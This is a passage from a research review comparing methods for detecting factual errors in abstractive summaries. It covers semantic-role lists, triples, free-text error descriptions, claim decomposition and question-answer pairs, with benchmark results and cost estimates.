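*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes SRLScore, the closest of these methods to question-answer pairs. A conventional role labeler makes a list for each verb, with slots for agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. A sentence about Mueller giving Mary a book becomes (Mueller, None, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). SRLScore makes these lists for both the source and the summary, finds the most similar source list for each summary list, and averages the similarities.

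Because SRLScore compares whole lists, it gives a lower score when a summary combines participants from different events. If the article says that Anna sued Ben and Carl sued Dora, the summary "Anna sued Dora" matches either lawsuit in two of its three filled slots. With equal weights and exact matching, it scores 67%, whereas the question-answer pairs give it 100%. But SRLScore has no slot for cause, so the comparison would probably leave out the measles in the Welsh summary. The method also depends on parsing the source correctly as well as the summary, and on recognizing different wordings of the same fact by comparing words.

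A non-expert could read such a list without much trouble, but the evaluation used only people's ratings of whole summaries. The average correlation with those ratings was between 0.43 and 0.45, about the same as for other metrics of the time.

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent attempt and uses a simpler method. It extracts triples of subject, verb and object with grammatical rules, compares the triples from the source, the model's summary and a human-written reference summary, and combines the overlaps into an index. Katwe and colleagues used the index to rank older systems such as BART and GPT-3.5, but they report no comparison with human error labels and no test of localization.

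Unsupported content can also raise the formula's score, because a triple that the summary shares with the reference counts even if the source doesn't contain it. Reference summaries written by journalists often include material from outside the source. The program also removes reporting verbs such as "said", so an accusation by the police can turn into a plain statement of fact.

The rules would miss many of the errors in the Welsh summary. "Died of measles" has no direct object, and the preposition rule covers only prepositions attached to nouns, so the rules produce no triple for the cause of death. The program also reduces every verb to its dictionary form, which removes the difference between an inquest that has opened and one that will open.

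## Whether language models need the summary divided first

A simpler procedure is to skip the parser, give a language model the source and the whole summary, and ask it to list every unsupported fact. The model reads each sentence in context, so it can work out who "she" is and notice that Anna sued Ben rather than Dora. It can also report a wrong colour, cause or order of events, which the question-answer pairs may not cover.

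### Errors described in sentences

Peisakhovsky and colleagues argue that this procedure should replace the older ones, and they built a benchmark called FINAL to test it. The benchmark describes each error briefly in ordinary language. In one example, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, both 39, landed on the Moon on 16 July 1969. The two descriptions are that the source gives Armstrong's age as 38 and that it dates the landing four days later. With question-answer pairs, the ages would at best appear inside a longer answer.

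They also object to question-answer pairs directly. In another example, a summary says the police investigated Amazon after a record number of sales, but the source says the police investigated Philips and mentions no record. The pair "When was someone investigated? Following Amazon's record number of sales" is unsupported, but that result doesn't show whether the company, the record or the timing is wrong. This objection applies to QASemConsistency too, because its answers are whole phrases. It applies less to another of their pairs, "What did Amazon accomplish?", because QASemConsistency's seven-slot template would replace "Amazon" with "someone".

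The summaries come from DeFacto, an earlier collection in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 1,650 summaries, including 500 in which the annotators had found no errors, and rewrote the explanations so that each description covered one error. They then had a language model suggest further errors and reviewed the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that had seemed error-free. They removed summaries that were almost entirely invented or too doubtful to label, which left 1,405. Since a language model helped to find the added errors, the benchmark may somewhat favor language models. It also lacks any errors that both the model and the people missed.

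Two descriptions of the same error rarely use the same words, so a program can't match them by wording alone. GPT-4o therefore matches each model's list of errors against the reference list. On 140 summaries whose errors people also matched by hand, 95% of GPT-4o's matches were right, and it found 92% of the human matches.

### Four ways of asking

The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for four models from 2024. In the last row, the model first splits the summary into claims, as in *FActScore*, then checks each claim separately, describes any errors and merges the duplicates.

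| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47 | 40 | 48 | 51 | 46 |
| With worked examples | 57 | 56 | 49 | 52 | 54 |
| With reasoning before the answer | 59 | 67 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| Claims checked one by one | 58 | 62 | 42 | 57 | 55 |

Reasoning about the whole summary beat checking claims by five points on average, but the lead falls to less than two points without Gemini, which found only 30% of the errors when it checked claims. Checking claims also did much better than the bare request, so the evidence against dividing a summary is weaker than the averages suggest.

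Even the best combination, Claude with reasoning, missed a third of the errors, and a third of the errors it listed were false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published their scores on FINAL.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tried first asking each model whether the summary had any errors, and requesting a list only if it said yes. This lowered the average from 60 to 54. The models recognized more of the faulty summaries when they had to list the errors than when they only had to say whether there were any, so asking where the errors are may help even someone who only wants to know whether a summary has any.

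### Typical misses and false alarms

The model most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. For example, an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88% of the replacements. Dividing the summary wouldn't obviously stop a model from relying on prior knowledge, since it could use the same knowledge to judge a single question-answer pair about Ryugu.

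Many false alarms occurred because the models failed to draw a simple inference. In others, the models flagged something the summary had left out, although the prompt limited them to checking what the summary stated. Question-answer pairs should largely prevent this second kind of error, because each judgment starts from something in the summary.

### Copying claims and checking them with another model

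*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that divides a text into claims before judging them. A language model extracts the claims, with instructions to copy each one exactly as written, even if it seems implausible or contradictory. Otherwise the model might correct an error while restating it, and the corrected claim would pass. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the same risk. QASemConsistency has a similar safeguard, since its answers are phrases from the summary, although the parser still writes the questions.

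A separate entailment model with 435 million parameters then judges the claims. This saves computing, because the larger model never has to read the long source. Oukelmoun and colleagues also wanted to avoid the tendency of language models to approve text that resembles their own. The entailment model compares each claim with the whole source and with smaller sections of it, down to about a sixteenth of the text, and keeps the strongest evidence on each side:

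claim score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

In the worked example, an article quotes a mayor in favour of a light-rail extension, but the summary says she opposed it. With illustrative probabilities of 0.18 for support and 0.86 for contradiction, the claim scores −0.68. A single claim scoring zero or below flags the whole text.

The table compares HallDetect with the same entailment model used to check the whole text against the whole source. The ranges cover three language models used to extract claims, and all figures are percentages.

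| Texts | F1, undivided | F1, HallDetect | Precision, undivided | Precision, HallDetect | Recall, undivided | Recall, HallDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 64 | 73–77 | 83 | 58–64 | 52 | 96–100 |
| Dialogue summaries | 29 | 33–36 | 21 | 21–22 | 46 | 82–95 |
| Summaries with planted errors | 47 | 68–73 | 57 | 53–62 | 39 | 86–95 |
| Biomedical answers | 43 | 46–67 | 36 | 31–51 | 54 | 89–98 |

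HallDetect catches far more of the faulty texts, but it also raises many more false alarms on news summaries, as expected when one bad claim is enough to mark a text as faulty. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they divided both the text and the source, so the improvement can't be attributed to dividing the text alone. They also didn't measure whether the flagged claims contained the errors.

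### Does division itself help?

Studies disagree about whether dividing a text into claims helps models check it, as Hu, Long and Wang (2025) point out in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting texts into two to four claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while requiring two to four times as much computation. *FaithLens* (2025) reports some improvement from a similar procedure, with the same increase in computation. In *CREDENCE*, which tests fact-checking with a small model, the gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points on statements that were already simple to 25.8 on dense scientific ones. Perhaps division helps most when the text is complicated and the checker is weak.

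Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately in *CLATTER*. They asked eight language models to judge texts in a single response, and added one instruction at a time. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with 100 examples of each kind of text.

| Instructions | Search-engine claims | Long answers | Dialogue summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the text | 71.0 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
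| Divide it into claims first | 71.1 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| Also separate contradicted from unmentioned claims | 73.1 | 79.5 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| Also find evidence for each claim | 74.5 | 83.1 | 71.6 | 76.4 |

Dividing the summary raised the models' average score above the baseline only when they also had to look more closely at the source. In a larger test on dialogue summaries, the full procedure raised the scores of all four reasoning models, by 1.4 to 9.6 points, but lowered the scores of all four ordinary models.

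*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about fact-checking. It finds that dividing a claim helps when each part comes with its own evidence, but can hurt when every part comes with the same evidence. A judge of question-answer pairs might therefore do better if it quotes a relevant passage before giving its verdict, but this is a guess based on results about claims rather than question-answer pairs.

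Eliav and colleagues also come closest to directly comparing a whole-summary prompt with predicate-argument pairs. Inspired by QA-SRL and QASemConsistency, they tried a prompt in which the model writes questions about a text, answers them from both the text and the source, and compares the answers. This prompt did better than the plain request. But the model wrote its own questions, without a parser or the template, and comparing two answers is closer to Q2 than to judging a question-answer pair. Nobody appears to have tested the parser's pairs against a whole-summary prompt on the same texts.

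Whether dividing the summary helps also depends on what counts as an error. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judges that listed an answer's claims with judges that assessed the answer as a whole, each using a single call. When wrong answers contradicted the reference, listing claims gave 96% to 98% accuracy across four models, and judging the whole gave 93% to 97%. When answers were wrong only because they were incomplete, judging the whole did better, by up to 15.5 points. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so the result for contradictions is more relevant here, although a popular misconception is probably easier to spot than one wrong relation in a news summary.

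### Long summaries and accumulated mistakes

*LongNovel* (2026) tests models on summaries of novels, with sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. Some errors come from real model output, and others were planted in human-written summaries. A "relation" error in this benchmark is a wrong tie between characters, such as a wrong family relationship. Swapping who acted and who was affected counts as an "entity" error, along with wrong names and places, so there is no separate figure for swapped roles.

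GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Wrong causes were also among the hardest errors for all the models. Questions about verbs and nouns often leave out order and cause. A model that reads the whole summary can in principle catch these errors, but in this test the models often missed them.

The researchers also tried cutting each summary into short segments, matching each segment to part of the novel, and failing the summary if any segment failed. With sources of about 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy from 68% to 51%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2's rose from 81% to 83%, a negligible change on 100 summaries. The researchers argue that more judgments give a weaker model more chances to make a mistake.

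Question-answer pairs carry the same risk. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported pairs at random, the chance of a false alarm in a fully supported summary rises from 17% with nine pairs to 48% with 32. The percentage score is affected much less, since one wrong rejection among 32 pairs lowers it by about three points.

### What each procedure costs

A five-sentence summary with 6.3 question-answer pairs per sentence needs about 32 judgments. Judging claims instead would take about 25, based on *Averaging Bias*, in which Zhang and colleagues split more than 10,000 summary sentences and got 4.7 claims per sentence in one collection and 5.0 in another. The table assumes a source of 1,000 tokens, a summary of 150, instructions of 200, and 15 for each claim or pair.

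| Procedure | Runs to divide the summary | Runs to judge | Tokens the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | None | 1 | 1,350 |
| Claims, one at a time | 1 | 25 | 30,000 |
| Pairs, one at a time | 1 per verb or event noun | 32 | 39,000 |
| Pairs, all in one prompt | 1 per verb or event noun | 1 | 1,700 |

Judging the pairs one at a time means reading about 29 times as much text as a single pass. The difference in computation is smaller, because software can often store the processed source and reuse it for each pair, and a small entailment model can do the judging. In a single pass, the model also has to write out its reasoning and its list, while a model judging pairs writes one word for each. Putting all the pairs in one prompt removes most of the extra reading, but the judgments may then influence one another, and the published accuracy figures for pairs don't cover that arrangement.

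### What a person can check afterwards

When a model checks a whole summary in one pass and lists only the errors, the list doesn't show which statements it checked and accepted. If the list doesn't mention the inquest, the model may have found that statement correct or may have skipped it. A list of question-answer pairs also includes the supported relations, so an auditor can compare it with the summary and see what the list is missing.

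But a list that can be audited isn't necessarily complete. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in 295 medical statements and recorded which unit each checker ranked as most suspicious. One checker extracted triples of subject, relation and object, but these touched the planted error in only 59% of the statements, and in 44% when the error was a wrong relation. Its top choice located the error 39% of the time, compared with 36% for a triple picked at random. A simple program that judged each clause located it 62% of the time, compared with 42% for a random clause. The triple checker was still among the better ones at deciding whether a whole text was faulty. The question-answer parser is a different tool, but gaps in its output limit the judge in the same way.

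Claims written by a language model may omit less of a text than the 2022 parser does. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 texts and found one inaccurate and three missing. The parser missed roughly one in four relations, but a claim can contain several relations, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

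Evaluations that use question-answer pairs are probably easier to repeat. Once the parser has written the pairs, researchers can keep them fixed and compare two judges on the same items. Free descriptions differ from one model to the next and need another model to match them. They also depend heavily on the prompt. Claude's F1 score on FINAL rose from 40 to 67 when the prompt included an instruction to reason first. Claims fall in between, because they have no fixed size.

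A good description is easier to use than a failed pair. "The source gives Armstrong's age as 38" identifies the mistake and supplies the correction, while a failed pair leaves the reader to look up the correction in the source. The reader still has to verify the description, because some false alarms in FINAL cited information that was in neither the source nor the summary. An editor with a strong model and one summary to correct would therefore do well to start with the whole-summary prompt. Someone who needs human labels, or wants to compare many systems on the same relations, has more reason to use the pairs.
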